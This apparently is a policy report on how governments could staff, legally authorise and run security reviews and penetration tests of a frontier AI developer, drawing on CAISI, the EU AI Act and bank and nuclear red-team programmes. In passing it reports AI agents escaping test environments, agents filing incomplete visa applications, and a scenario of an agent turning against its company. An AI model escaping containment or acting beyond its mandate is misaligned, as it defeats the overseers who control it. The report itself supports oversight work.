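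IFP recommends all three as stopgaps but warns that together they would not be enough for even its limited version of CAISI. If the loan is free, the home agency has an incentive to recall its expert when it gets busy. Reimbursement makes the loan easier to defend, but at IFP's rate a borrowed specialist would cost CAISI about $29,000 a month.

#### A standing task force

The main existing example is the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced it in November 2024. Its founding members were the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security (including CISA), and the National Institutes of Health. CAISI took over as chair when it replaced the AI Safety Institute, and by May 2026 people from more than ten agencies were taking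 part.

The members develop new tests together, assess national security risks and carry out red-team exercises. Each contributes its own experts, equipment and money. They can take part in CAISI's evaluations. CAISI had carried out more than 40 by May, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026), but that count includes any done without the other agencies.

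TRAINS continued through a change of president and grew after the Commerce Department reorganised the institute that founded it. But its members take part by choice. The announcement names a chair but sets out no procedure for resolving disputes, and an official at Commerce cannot give orders to the NSA. If the Energy Department recalled its weapons experts halfway through a test of Developer D's model, CAISI could complain to the White House but could not make them stay.

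The Justice Department's new AI task force shows how much easier this is inside one department. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that the task force will sort out overlapping investigations among the department's divisions and has absorbed the staff and open cases of an earlier task force. When two divisions disagree, the attorney general can decide, but no one below the president's staff can do that for the agencies in TRAINS.

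#### A new independent body

A body with its own employees and a budget set by law would be the hardest for other agencies to disrupt. It could pay specialists under its own rules, and its director could quickly settle disagreements between cybersecurity experts and biologists. But Congress would first have to create it, and someone would then have to recruit staff, find secure offices and obtain clearances, none of which could be done within Developer D's 90 days.

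The body would also still depend on the NSA for intelligence about foreign attackers and for the classified threshold, unless Congress gave it a legal right to both. Its funding could be a problem too. IFP supports the EPIC Act, a bill that would create a foundation through which companies and charities could support NIST's work, including CAISI's. That might suit a research fellowship, but if AI companies helped to pay the people who inspect them, government inspectors would have the same conflict of interest as private auditors.

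#### Proposals for joint teams

Published proposals deal mostly with testing models. IFP suggests that CAISI develop its chemical, biological and nuclear tests with Homeland Security and the Energy Department, and work with intelligence agencies on how people use AI abroad. Liu would also have research centres help assess cyber capability. Neither proposal describes a joint team that would also audit a developer's records and break into its network, so officials would have to design that part themselves.

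For a first review, the most workable choice is a lead agency with staff seconded from other agencies, found through TRAINS. CAISI should lead because its agreements with AI companies can let its testers attack models in ways the companies' terms of service forbid, as NIST (2026) explained in a presentation to its advisers. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

The NSA is the obvious alternative for the lead because it has far more experience with foreign spies, but putting it in charge of the whole team would worsen the concentration of power that worries Liu. It already decides which models are covered, and it may want to keep some software flaws secret for its own use.

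### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force sits above all these agencies. It is the White House task force that has told developers to hire external auditors by 31 December, and "super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Trump announced the force's leaders on 4 October, and CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) reports that the force answers to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

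| Member | Post | Role in the force |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of National Intelligence | Chair; helps run a working group on the September accord with AI companies |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Vice chair |
| Emil Michael | Under secretary at the Defense Department | Vice chair; builds the system for reporting AI incidents |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Vice chair |
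| JD Vance | Vice President | Member |
| Pete Hegseth | Defense Secretary | Member |
| David Sacks and Condoleezza Rice | Former AI adviser to Trump; former secretary of state | Outside participants |

The list comes from Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, which drew on reports of the force's charter. The two specific assignments come from *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, runs the working group with Clayton.

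The force coordinates federal policy on AI and has to recommend how the government should oversee it. Its report will cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. Under its charter, the force also has to consider whether AI companies should be legally required to report security breaches to the government. At its first official meeting, it commissioned a separate study from the president's science advisers on threats to infrastructure, biosecurity and the control of models.

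The White House AI task force should report to Trump around 1 February 2027, 120 days after he set it up. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) counts the 120 days from the adoption of the charter on 15 October, which would give 12 February. If Developer D's 90 days begin in December, both dates fall before the release, so the review team may have to adjust to new policy during its work.

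Clayton has said that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat". So far the force has relied on pressure. After AI agents that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, officials immediately told the company to help those affected and prevent a repeat, Clayton said (MeriTalk, 2026). The force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to a White House account that Stan cites from Bloomberg.

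The force would be most useful to a joint team for settling disputes. Its chair coordinates the intelligence agencies, its members include the Defense Secretary, and it has direct access to the president. Kupor's office, which runs federal hiring policy, could also speed up recruitment. But none of the force's four leaders works for the Commerce Department, so CAISI might have to argue its case to officials with closer ties to rival agencies. The force also has no authority from Congress, which Representative Lori Trahan has criticised, and a future president could abolish it in a day. Officials should write down now how they will settle disputes, and use the force as a last resort.

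### A team for Developer D

This example team splits the work between government staff and private firms as described earlier. The roles, clearances and hours are invented, and a real review might need twice as many people.

| Role | Home organisation | Clearance | People × weeks | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team leader | CAISI | Top secret | 1 × 13 | 13 |
| Lawyer | Commerce Department | Secret | 1 × 6 | 6 |
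| Testers of cyber capability | CAISI (2) and NSA (2) | Top secret | 4 × 5 | 20 |
| Testers of biological and chemical capability | Energy Department laboratories (2) and National Institutes of Health (1) | Top secret or equivalent | 3 × 4 | 12 |
| Specialist in AI agents | CAISI | Top secret | 1 × 6 | 6 |
| Director of the penetration test | CISA | Top secret | 1 × 10 | 10 |
| Adviser on foreign spies' methods | NSA | Top secret | 1 × 8 | 8 |
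| Staff who repeat a sample of the private checks | NIST's Information Technology Laboratory | None | 2 × 3 | 6 |
| **Government total** | | | **14 people** | **81** |
| Penetration testers | Private firm or federally funded research centre | Secret | 8 × 6 | 48 |
| Testers of safeguards | Private firm | None | 4 × 6 | 24 |
| Auditors of records | Private audit firm | None | 6 × 8 | 48 |
| **Private total** | | | **18 people** | **120** |

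The whole review takes 32 people and 201 person-weeks. At IFP's rate of $350,000 per post, the government's 81 person-weeks would cost about $545,000. CAISI would supply 29 of those person-weeks, or about 7% of 33 people's time over 13 weeks. It could manage that for one company, but if five companies planned releases in the same quarter, the reviews would take about a third of CAISI's staff time, and its other work would suffer.

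The AI agent specialist should work alongside the penetration testers every day. The testers might find a minor flaw in a server that only Developer D's internal agents can reach. The flaw would look harmless on its own, as the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent did, but the specialist may know how to make one of Developer D's agents exploit it.

Each team member should have access only to the secrets their work requires. The biologists don't need to know where the weights are, and the records auditors don't need to see the classified threshold. The executive order already makes government access to covered models subject to rules on confidentiality and insider risk. Because the team comes from so many organisations, its leader should keep a list of who may see what and have Developer D confirm it.

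Before the review starts, each agency should sign an agreement that names its people, states who pays them and commits them until the work is done. An agency that needs someone back should give two weeks' notice and send a replacement with the same skills. The agreement would be hard to enforce, but a senior official who has signed it will find it more awkward to break.

If CISA recalled the director of the penetration test, another qualified official could take over. But if the NSA recalled its testers, nobody on the team could tell whether the model's cyber capability exceeded the classified threshold, though CAISI could still measure that capability with unclassified tests. The leader should therefore schedule the NSA's part first.

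The team leader should settle disputes about methods and timetable within a day, but should not overrule specialists on results, because doing so may hide the most important finding. If CAISI's testers think the model could run a serious attack and the NSA's testers disagree, the report should give both views with the evidence for each. The NSA's director would still decide whether to designate the model, but with the disagreement on record.

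## Obtaining the legal power to enter and test

The review team for Developer D has people and a leader, but it doesn't yet have the legal right to do anything inside the company. It needs four powers: to demand documents, to examine a model, to enter premises, and to attack live systems. Officials often call all four "inspection", which causes problems because a law that grants one may not grant the others. For example, a team with an order for access logs still needs separate authority to enter a data centre, and further authority to attack the systems inside it.

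| Power | With the developer's consent | Without consent, in the US | Without consent, in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Subpoenas and similar orders, if an agency has them for that purpose | Article 91 of the AI Act |
| Examine a model | CAISI's agreements | No clear power | Article 92 of the AI Act |
| Enter premises | Buildings the developer controls | A warrant under an inspection law, but no federal inspection law deals with AI models | No express power over AI models |
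| Attack live systems | Systems the developer controls | No clear power | No express power |

### Consent and the CAISI agreements

In August 2024 CAISI's predecessor signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, they provide for access to each company's major new models before and after release, and for joint research on risks and how to reduce them. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, called the memoranda non-binding.

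CAISI had renegotiated both earlier agreements by May 2026, when it announced agreements with three more developers. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards so that its testers can measure dangerous capabilities properly.

Neither announcement mentions searching a company's records, entering its buildings or attacking its network. The agreements may go further than the announcements, but officials should assume that they don't. A similar agreement with Developer D would let government staff test the new model but would not give the auditors and penetration testers permission to start.

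A developer that has signed an agreement can probably still withhold a good deal. Developers frequently, but not always, give testers a version of the model without its full safeguards, so Developer D might offer only the version with safeguards in place. It might also let testers send questions to the model without showing them the weights or code. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the 2024 agreements made no provision for public transparency about the tests, so the public might never find out what was withheld.

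If Developer D withdrew from a non-binding memorandum, CAISI could not ask a court to enforce it. CAISI's testers would lose access to the unreleased model and any permission to attack the product in ways that the terms of service forbid. They could still test the released product as ordinary customers. NIST's May announcement does not specify whether the newer agreements are more binding.

Withdrawing permission is more serious during a penetration test, because testers who carry on without it may be committing a crime. Developer D should therefore sign a separate agreement for the whole review. It should name the systems and the testers, including those from private firms. It should also require the testers to stop at once if the company withdraws permission, but allow them to keep and report the evidence they already have.

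Officials have to be careful about how they get that signature. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, expect developers to accept a short testing period voluntarily, since none of them wants to have skipped the test before a disaster. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary schemes tend to become standards that companies feel they must meet. This kind of pressure probably causes no legal problem. But US courts disregard consent to a search if officials coerced it, so threatening to shut down Developer D's products could undermine the agreement.

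### Computer-crime law and its exception for government

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. Penetration testers therefore need permission from someone entitled to give it.

Government testers may be exempt under Section 1030(f), which excludes any "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of a law enforcement agency or a US intelligence agency. A U.S. Department of Justice manual treats such activity as explicitly outside the offence. The exemption does not necessarily allow the NSA to try to break into any company it chooses.

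The exception covers only "lawfully authorized" activity. It removes a criminal penalty but doesn't give anyone the power to break in, so an agency must find that power in another law. The Congressional Research Service (2012) also reads the exception as covering law enforcement activity that is "otherwise permissible".

*Prosecuting the CIA* (Taterka, 2016) found that no court had interpreted the exception or decided what makes an activity lawfully authorised. It argued that the CIA could not rely on the exception for a search that led to a dispute with the Senate's intelligence committee, because the search violated the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. The article is ten years old and concerns a very different dispute, but a company could use the same argument against a government team that broke into its network uninvited.

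The exception also fits this team poorly. The NSA is an intelligence agency, but CAISI is neither an intelligence agency nor a law enforcement agency, and CISA probably isn't either. The private testers who would do most of the breaking in don't belong to any agency. A court might treat them as part of a government operation, but no sensible firm would rely on that argument when sending in its staff, so the testers need Developer D's written permission.

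### What US agencies can do without consent

CISA could not force Developer D to admit a tester. It can scan a private company's systems, assess its defences and even run a penetration test, but only if the company asks. Its binding directives apply to civilian federal agencies. It can also issue a narrow kind of subpoena to find out who owns a vulnerable device connected to critical infrastructure, so that it can warn the owner.

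Ball and Frazier point to a response fund that CISA could use if a serious cyber incident were imminent. It pays for help such as vulnerability assessments and searches for intruders. The fund could help a hospital prepare for attacks that use Developer D's model, but it wouldn't give CISA the right to examine the model beforehand.

The NSA has a mandate to work with AI companies but no general power over them. A presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, directs the NSA's AI Security Center and several other agencies to work with industry on the security of data centres. The Congressional Research Service suggests that this could include joint testing and technical support. To spy on an American company inside the United States, the NSA generally needs a court order and evidence that links its target to a foreign power, so an interest in the company's security would not be enough to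 justify an uninvited break-in.

Documents are easier to get. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, can order companies to produce records when it investigates unfair or deceptive practices. If Developer D had told customers that nobody could steal its weights, the commission could demand the records behind that claim.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 has the broadest wording of the US laws that might provide this power. It allows the government to gather information on the industrial base, including by inspecting companies' "books, records and properties". President Biden relied on the act for AI testing requirements in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump rescinded in 2025. No court has decided whether the act authorizes such requirements.

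Ball and Frazier doubt it. They argue that the information power exists mainly to help administer the act, for example by finding weak points in supply chains, and that forcing a company to hand over a model doesn't fit neatly under any part of it. They favour voluntary testing, which gives them some reason to read the act narrowly. Still, a government that relied on the act to inspect Developer D's data centre would risk a lawsuit that could easily last longer than the 90 days.

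### Inspections without a warrant

Some pending bills would give inspectors some form of a right of entry, but the Fourth Amendment would still limit how they used it. Three Supreme Court cases set most of the limits.

In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a federal workplace-safety inspector wanted to inspect the non-public part of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho. The owner refused because the inspector had no warrant, and the Supreme Court sided with the owner. But the Court made this kind of warrant fairly easy to get. The agency doesn't need evidence that the business has broken the law if it can show that it picked the business under a neutral inspection plan.

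In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the US Supreme Court upheld a warrantless search of a Brooklyn junkyard where police found stolen vehicles. It reasoned that the owner of a "closely regulated" business has less expectation of privacy. Warrantless inspections of such businesses are still allowed only if the government has a substantial interest, the inspections are necessary, and the law tells owners what to expect and limits when, where and what inspectors may search.

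In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the US Supreme Court struck down a city rule that let police demand hotel guest registers on the spot. The Court held that the city had to let a hotel challenge the demand before a neutral decision-maker before punishing it for refusing. The Court also declined to treat hotels as closely regulated, noting that it had put only four industries in that category: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards.

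Developer D looks more like the hotel than the junkyard, because it needs no federal licence to train or sell a model. If Congress created a detailed licensing system, the government could argue that AI had become closely regulated. Lower courts have accepted that argument for other trades, including commercial trucking, but no court has ruled on it for an AI developer. Congress would be safer giving inspectors a quick way to get a warrant. A judge can issue one without notifying the company, so inspectors could still arrive unannounced.

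None of these cases involved an inspector who tried to bypass the locks, so it is also untested whether an inspection warrant could authorise an attack on live systems. A judge would probably want Congress to authorise this clearly first, because an attack, unlike a visual inspection, can crash a server.

### Trade secrets

Developer D may worry more about what the inspectors take away than about the inspectors themselves. The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to register pesticides, and it objected that the agency could use the data to assess competitors' products and disclose some of it to the public.

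The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may have to pay for destroying their value. Whether Monsanto had a claim depended on what the law promised when it submitted each set of data. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company had marked as trade secrets, and breaking that guarantee could be a "taking" that required compensation. After 1978, the law told companies in advance how the government could use their data, so Monsanto could not claim a taking of data it chose to submit on those terms.

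For Developer D, the danger is disclosure. Testing the model does little to reduce the value of its secrets if officials keep them confidential. But if officials promise confidentiality and then show the company's training methods to a rival, the government could have to pay a very large sum. The June executive order calls for confidentiality and intellectual-property protection when the government gets early access, but Ropes & Gray notes that the details are still open to negotiation.

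Congress could try to avoid paying compensation by making disclosure a condition of selling a model, but it is unclear whether that would work. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to apply the *Monsanto* reasoning to raisin growers, partly because raisins, unlike pesticides, are not dangerous. No court has decided whether a frontier model is more like raisins or a pesticide, though the government has a decent argument that a model able to plan a cyberattack is more like a pesticide.

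### Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Office has compulsory powers over documents and models, which it has been able to use since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, reports that the office prefers "technical compliance dialogues" as a first step and may use formal powers if the dialogues don't resolve its concerns.

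The first formal step is a request for information under Article 91. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the office must state the request's legal basis and purpose, identify what it wants, set a deadline and warn of possible fines for false or incomplete answers. The office could ask Developer D how it protects its weights and what earlier penetration tests found.

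If a company's answers to the AI Office aren't enough to judge whether it complies with the EU AI Act, the office can conduct its own evaluation of the model under Article 92. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger from the most capable models that could affect the EU as a whole. The office must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states, but it doesn't need the board's approval.

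The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal testing and safeguards before the Commission requests access to the model. The office doesn't have to hold one, so Developer D couldn't insist on it to gain time. The access request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for refusing.

Article 92 mentions access through software interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives a much longer list, including the model weights, the hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model runs. Evaluators can ask for every level of access the company's own employees have. The Commission must specify what it wants and keep the request appropriate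 to the purpose of the evaluation.

The Commission can also make a developer switch off logs that would record the evaluators' activity. Otherwise Developer D could watch the tests and work out what the evaluators were looking for. But companies also use these logs to detect theft, so Developer D might not notice if someone stole an evaluator's password while they were off. The regulation allows this measure only as far as necessary. Evaluators would be wise to keep and protect their own logs.

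The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. It can pick them through a public call, from a standing list, from the act's scientific panel or through procurement. It must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with an AI company, and whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. Developer D could object to an expert in writing but would have no veto. This is a stronger safeguard than the FRONTIER Act, which lets the developer pick from licensed organisations. However, the Commission may struggle to find good testers who haven't recently worked for the industry.

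### Whether Article 92 reaches a penetration test

Suppose the AI Office wants to know whether a criminal group could reach the model weights from a Developer D employee's laptop. Could it use Article 92 to send in a team to test this?

The AI Act arguably allows the AI Office to penetration-test developers. It requires developers of models with systemic risk to protect the model and its physical infrastructure, and the office may evaluate a model to check compliance. The implementing regulation expressly mentions hosting infrastructure and employee-level access. With both, evaluators could start with the access a disloyal employee would have and see how far they got.

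The argument against is better, because Article 92 concerns evaluations "of the general-purpose AI model", and the laptop, the email system and the reception desk are not part of the model. The developer also grants the evaluators access after a request stating its purpose, and a realistic intruder would send no such request. Neither text mentions intrusion or attacks. EU legislators have provided for entry and testing explicitly in other laws. The Digital Markets Act allows the Commission to enter company premises, and the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance require some institutions to undergo threat-led penetration tests.

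Article 92 probably lets evaluators examine how Developer D stores and protects the weights on the servers that run the model, but probably doesn't let them penetration-test the company's other systems. No court has ruled on either point. The AI Office might also be able to inspect a developer's premises under its separate powers over products the developer builds on its own model, such as a chatbot, because EU product-safety law provides for inspections of business premises. This use of those powers is also untested, and it would not let EU officials enter a data centre in the United States.

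### How the AI Office has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests on the 26th. The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Euractiv reports that a company that ignores one can expect another, and risks a fine if it ignores the second.

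Some of the questions were ones an auditor at Developer D would ask. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the EU wanted to know how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model after release.

In November the office sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, this time about AI agents that had escaped from test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the office asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. That is a good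 reason to want the other powers as well, since a company can't hand over information it never had.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. None of these accounts mentions an evaluation under Article 92, the office's strongest investigative power, so the office appears not to have used it yet.

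The European Commission is preparing to use its legal power to test AI models. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure environments in which to test advanced models itself. Fortune (2026) reports that the AI Office was due to gain 38 staff and that the Commission reserves the right to interview company employees during investigations.

The November questions also raised a dispute over whether the AI Act applies before release, which matters for Developer D's unreleased model. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that the act generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, and that some experts therefore think it doesn't cover the agents' escapes. A Commission official said the act can apply once a model breaks out and affects the EU market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, says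 the Commission can evaluate models before release. Until a court settles the matter, Developer D could argue that the office must wait until day 90.

### Whose consent Developer D's review needs

Developer D can permit the US team to attack D's own offices, computers and data centre, but not the two data centres that belong to D's cloud supplier. Similarly, a tenant can let the police search a rented flat, but not the landlord's office or the flat next door.

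| What the team wants to test | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| Developer D's offices, computers and own data centre | Developer D, plus the landlord for any break-in at a rented building |
| Developer D's accounts and rented servers at the cloud supplier | Developer D, within the supplier's rules on customer testing |
| The supplier's buildings, staff, administrator accounts and the software that separates its customers | The cloud supplier |
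| Data belonging to the supplier's other customers | Each customer, so in practice the team should stay away from it |
| Systems run by the 150 software suppliers | Each supplier whose systems the team would touch |
| Employees' personal phones and home networks | Each employee |

Large cloud companies often let customers test their own rented servers without special permission, but forbid some methods, such as flooding a service with traffic. Under those terms, the team could check whether Developer D had set up its storage carelessly. They could not check whether one of the cloud supplier's administrators could copy the weights, even though a foreign intelligence service might well start with that administrator.

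Developer D's signed consent would give testers little legal protection if they strayed into the supplier's systems. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows both criminal prosecution and lawsuits by victims. An honest mistake would probably not lead to criminal charges, since the main offences require intent, but the supplier could still demand that the private testing firm pay the cost of investigating the intrusion. The firm should be especially careful with autonomous AI agents that search for weaknesses, because an agent may follow a connection from Developer D's server into the supplier's network before anyone notices.

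The EU's rules have a similar gap. The Commission can demand access to the infrastructure that hosts a model, but it is the developer that must provide it. If the cloud supplier refused to open its systems, Developer D could give the Commission only the access its contract allowed.

Officials should therefore approach the supplier on day 1, with Developer D's help. The supplier will want assurances about its other customers, and its lawyers may need weeks to agree to them. A single agreement between the government, the testing firm, Developer D and the supplier would be best, because all four would then have permitted the same acts on the same dates. If a data centre is abroad, the team also needs a local lawyer and probably the host government's agreement.

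The supplier may still refuse. The team could then ask the supplier for its latest independent security audit and run a narrower test with Developer D's consent. Developer D could give the testers a copy of what a dishonest administrator at the supplier could take, such as an encrypted file of dummy weights. If the testers could read the file, Developer D's encryption would have failed, regardless of the supplier's defences. Even if they couldn't, the supplier's own systems would remain untested at two of the three sites, and the team should say so in its report to the minister.

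## Planning a penetration test and setting its limits

Once Developer D has given signed consent, officials must decide what the testers will try to steal, how long they get and who can stop them. Bank supervisors have the most experience with these decisions. British supervisors have overseen attacks on banks' live systems since 2014 under the Bank of England's CBEST programme. The European Central Bank (ECB) has a similar framework, TIBER-EU, and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes such tests compulsory for the most important financial firms.

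DORA's detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which copies TIBER-EU's method. The ECB has published a guide to using TIBER-EU for the compulsory tests of significant banks, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025).

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) allows authorities to use the method outside finance. A European government could therefore invite an AI developer to take a TIBER-EU test without a new law, although the company could decline.

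### Who does what in a bank test

The authority orders the test, approves the plan and follows every phase, but it doesn't carry out the attack. Under DORA, it appoints a test manager and at least one alternate for each test. The Commission encourages authorities not to have these managers do ordinary supervision of the same bank during the test.

The bank forms a control team of a few senior employees who know about the test, manage its risks and can halt it. They hire a threat-intelligence provider, an outside firm that works out who might attack the bank and how. They also choose the red team. The bank's defenders, known as the blue team, aren't told about the test.

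The bank chooses its own testers, but the authority can reject them. DORA normally requires an outside red team to have a manager with at least five years' experience and two testers with at least two years each. The testing firm must also supply five references and carry insurance. A bank can sometimes use its own employees as testers, but it must hire outsiders for every third test. CBEST accepts only firms that the Bank of England has accredited.

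Developer D could hire its testers in the same way, from firms with security clearances. The CISA official directing the test should be able to reject any tester.

### The phases and how long they take

In the preparation phase, the bank and the authority agree on the scope of the test. Under DORA, the bank has three months from the authority's notice to submit a project plan and a code name, and six months to submit the scope. It must list all its critical functions and explain why any are left out of the scope. In CBEST, the regulator proposes which services to test, and the control team identifies the systems that support them.

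The threat-intelligence provider then looks for anything that would help an attacker, such as leaked passwords or employees' posts about their work. It proposes attack scenarios based on real groups, and the head of the control team picks at least three. One of them may involve a hypothetical future threat. At Developer D, officials could use that scenario to simulate an AI agent turning against the company, though after the Hugging Face breach this threat is no longer purely hypothetical.

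During the attack, the testers try to capture "flags", which are targets agreed in advance, such as access to a payment system. They report progress at least weekly. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a working login, so they can test the next layer of defence. If a defender notices the attack, the control team proposes a way to continue in secret, and the test managers must approve it.

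Afterwards, the control team tells the defenders about the test, and the testers and defenders replay the attack together. The authority then certifies that the test followed the rules. The certificate must include the dates, the functions tested and the length of the attack, but it doesn't have to include whether the testers succeeded. A minister who sees a similar certificate for Developer D should ask for the report behind it.

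| Phase | CBEST, typical | DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 6 weeks | Up to 6 months to submit the scope |
| Threat intelligence | 10 weeks | Usually about 4 weeks |
| Attack | 14 weeks | At least 12 weeks |
| Closure | 4 weeks | Up to 10 weeks for reports and the replay, then up to 8 for a summary and a plan for fixes |

The CBEST phases add up to 34 weeks, but the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* puts the average project at 9 to 12 months. A DORA test in which every stage ran to its deadline would take about 60 weeks, plus the authority's time to approve documents. Developer D has 13 weeks until its release, which is only slightly longer than the minimum DORA sets for the attack alone.

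DORA requires a test at least every three years, but the authority can ask for a different frequency, according to Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26*. The ECB treats three years as the norm because the tests are expensive. CBEST has no fixed interval. The regulator can request a test as part of routine supervision or after an incident, and a firm can ask for one itself, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. Three years would be too long for Developer D, which might release several models and open new data centres in that time. It would be more sensible to test it every year, and again after any major change in where it keeps the weights.

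### What the bank tests have found

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 assessments, in which testers used 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per firm. Many of the weaknesses they exploited were basic, such as unpatched software, passwords in spreadsheets and helpdesks that didn't check who was calling. Some firms had poorly tuned alarms, or too little separation between their software development systems and those that serve customers.

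These results are good evidence that live attacks find problems even at closely supervised firms. The report doesn't give the number of failed attempts or how often testers reached their final targets, so the results are a poor measure of the firms' overall security. It also doesn't name the firms, so outsiders can't check whether a particular bank has improved.

A commentator in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* called CBEST tests "limited point in time assessments" and wanted firms to combine them with continuous automated testing. This criticism applies even more to an AI developer, whose systems change constantly. The Bank of England urges firms to change testers between assessments, since a new team brings different methods.

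Neither CBEST nor TIBER-EU has a pass mark. The ECB wants everyone involved to work together and learn from the test, and a bank that can't fail it has less reason to hide its weak points. But the lack of a pass mark also means nobody has decided in advance how strong an attacker a bank must be able to stop.

### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines in advance an attack that every nuclear power plant must be able to defeat, called the design basis threat. The public description includes well-trained, armed attackers who may have help from an insider, but the details are secret. In "force-on-force" exercises, a mock attack team tries to reach equipment whose loss could damage the reactor core, while the plant's guards try to stop it. A 2005 law requires an exercise at each plant at least once every three years.

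A plant can fail the exercise. If a serious weakness is exposed, the operator must quickly add temporary protection, such as extra guards, and the NRC carries out further inspections. During the 1990s, an earlier version of the programme found significant weaknesses at nearly half the plants tested. Failures have been much rarer in recent years, according to the NRC's public reports to Congress. The reports leave out most details for security reasons, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the drop is due to better guards and how much to easier exercises.

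The Government Accountability Office criticised the exercises in 2003 because plants had used more guards than on a normal day, and the attackers had carried rubber guns and lacked training in terrorist tactics. In 2006 it reported that the NRC appeared to have set the design basis threat partly according to what the industry thought it could defend against. The industry had also hired Wackenhut to supply the mock attackers, although the company already guarded about half the plants.

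The nuclear model would give Developer D a clear target, but officials shouldn't copy it completely. The NRC doesn't require plants to defend against attacks by an enemy state, but foreign intelligence services are among the most likely thieves an AI developer faces.

Officials could combine a pass-fail test with an ungraded search for weaknesses. The test could require Developer D to meet at least SL2, RAND's level for defending against a single professional hacker with $10,000 and several weeks. The company would fail if one tester with those resources reached the model weights. The rest of the team could then use stronger attacks to find other weaknesses.

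### What must change for an AI developer

In bank tests, testers often check whether an attacker could disrupt a service, but a thief who wants model weights may prefer to disrupt nothing. The thief needs only one copy, so the test at Developer D should cover every place where the auditors find one. The testers should never remove the real weights, because that would create another copy to protect. Instead, Developer D should place a dummy file of the same size and with the same protection beside each copy. If the testers can send terabytes of dummy data out of the building without setting off an alarm, a thief could probably do the same with the real weights.

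The team needs suppliers' consent, and a joint test is one way to involve them. Under DORA, several banks that share a supplier can take a joint test, and at least one scenario must then include the supplier's systems. AI developers that rent from the same cloud company could also share a test.

EU financial supervisors can also inspect technology suppliers they have designated as critical. Under DORA, a supplier that doesn't cooperate risks a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. Supervisors have these powers to protect the financial system, so they couldn't use them just to check how a cloud company guards Developer D's weights.

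Testing can also disrupt training runs, which can occupy thousands of chips for months. If a tester crashes a run, the company loses the work done since it last saved a copy. If Developer D saves a copy every four hours, a crash could waste up to four hours of computing, plus the time to restart. A tester who altered the training data could do worse damage, because the company might not notice until the model was finished. Developer D may therefore ask to exclude the training cluster from the test. Officials should refuse, because the newest weights are there, but they should give testers read-only access to it.

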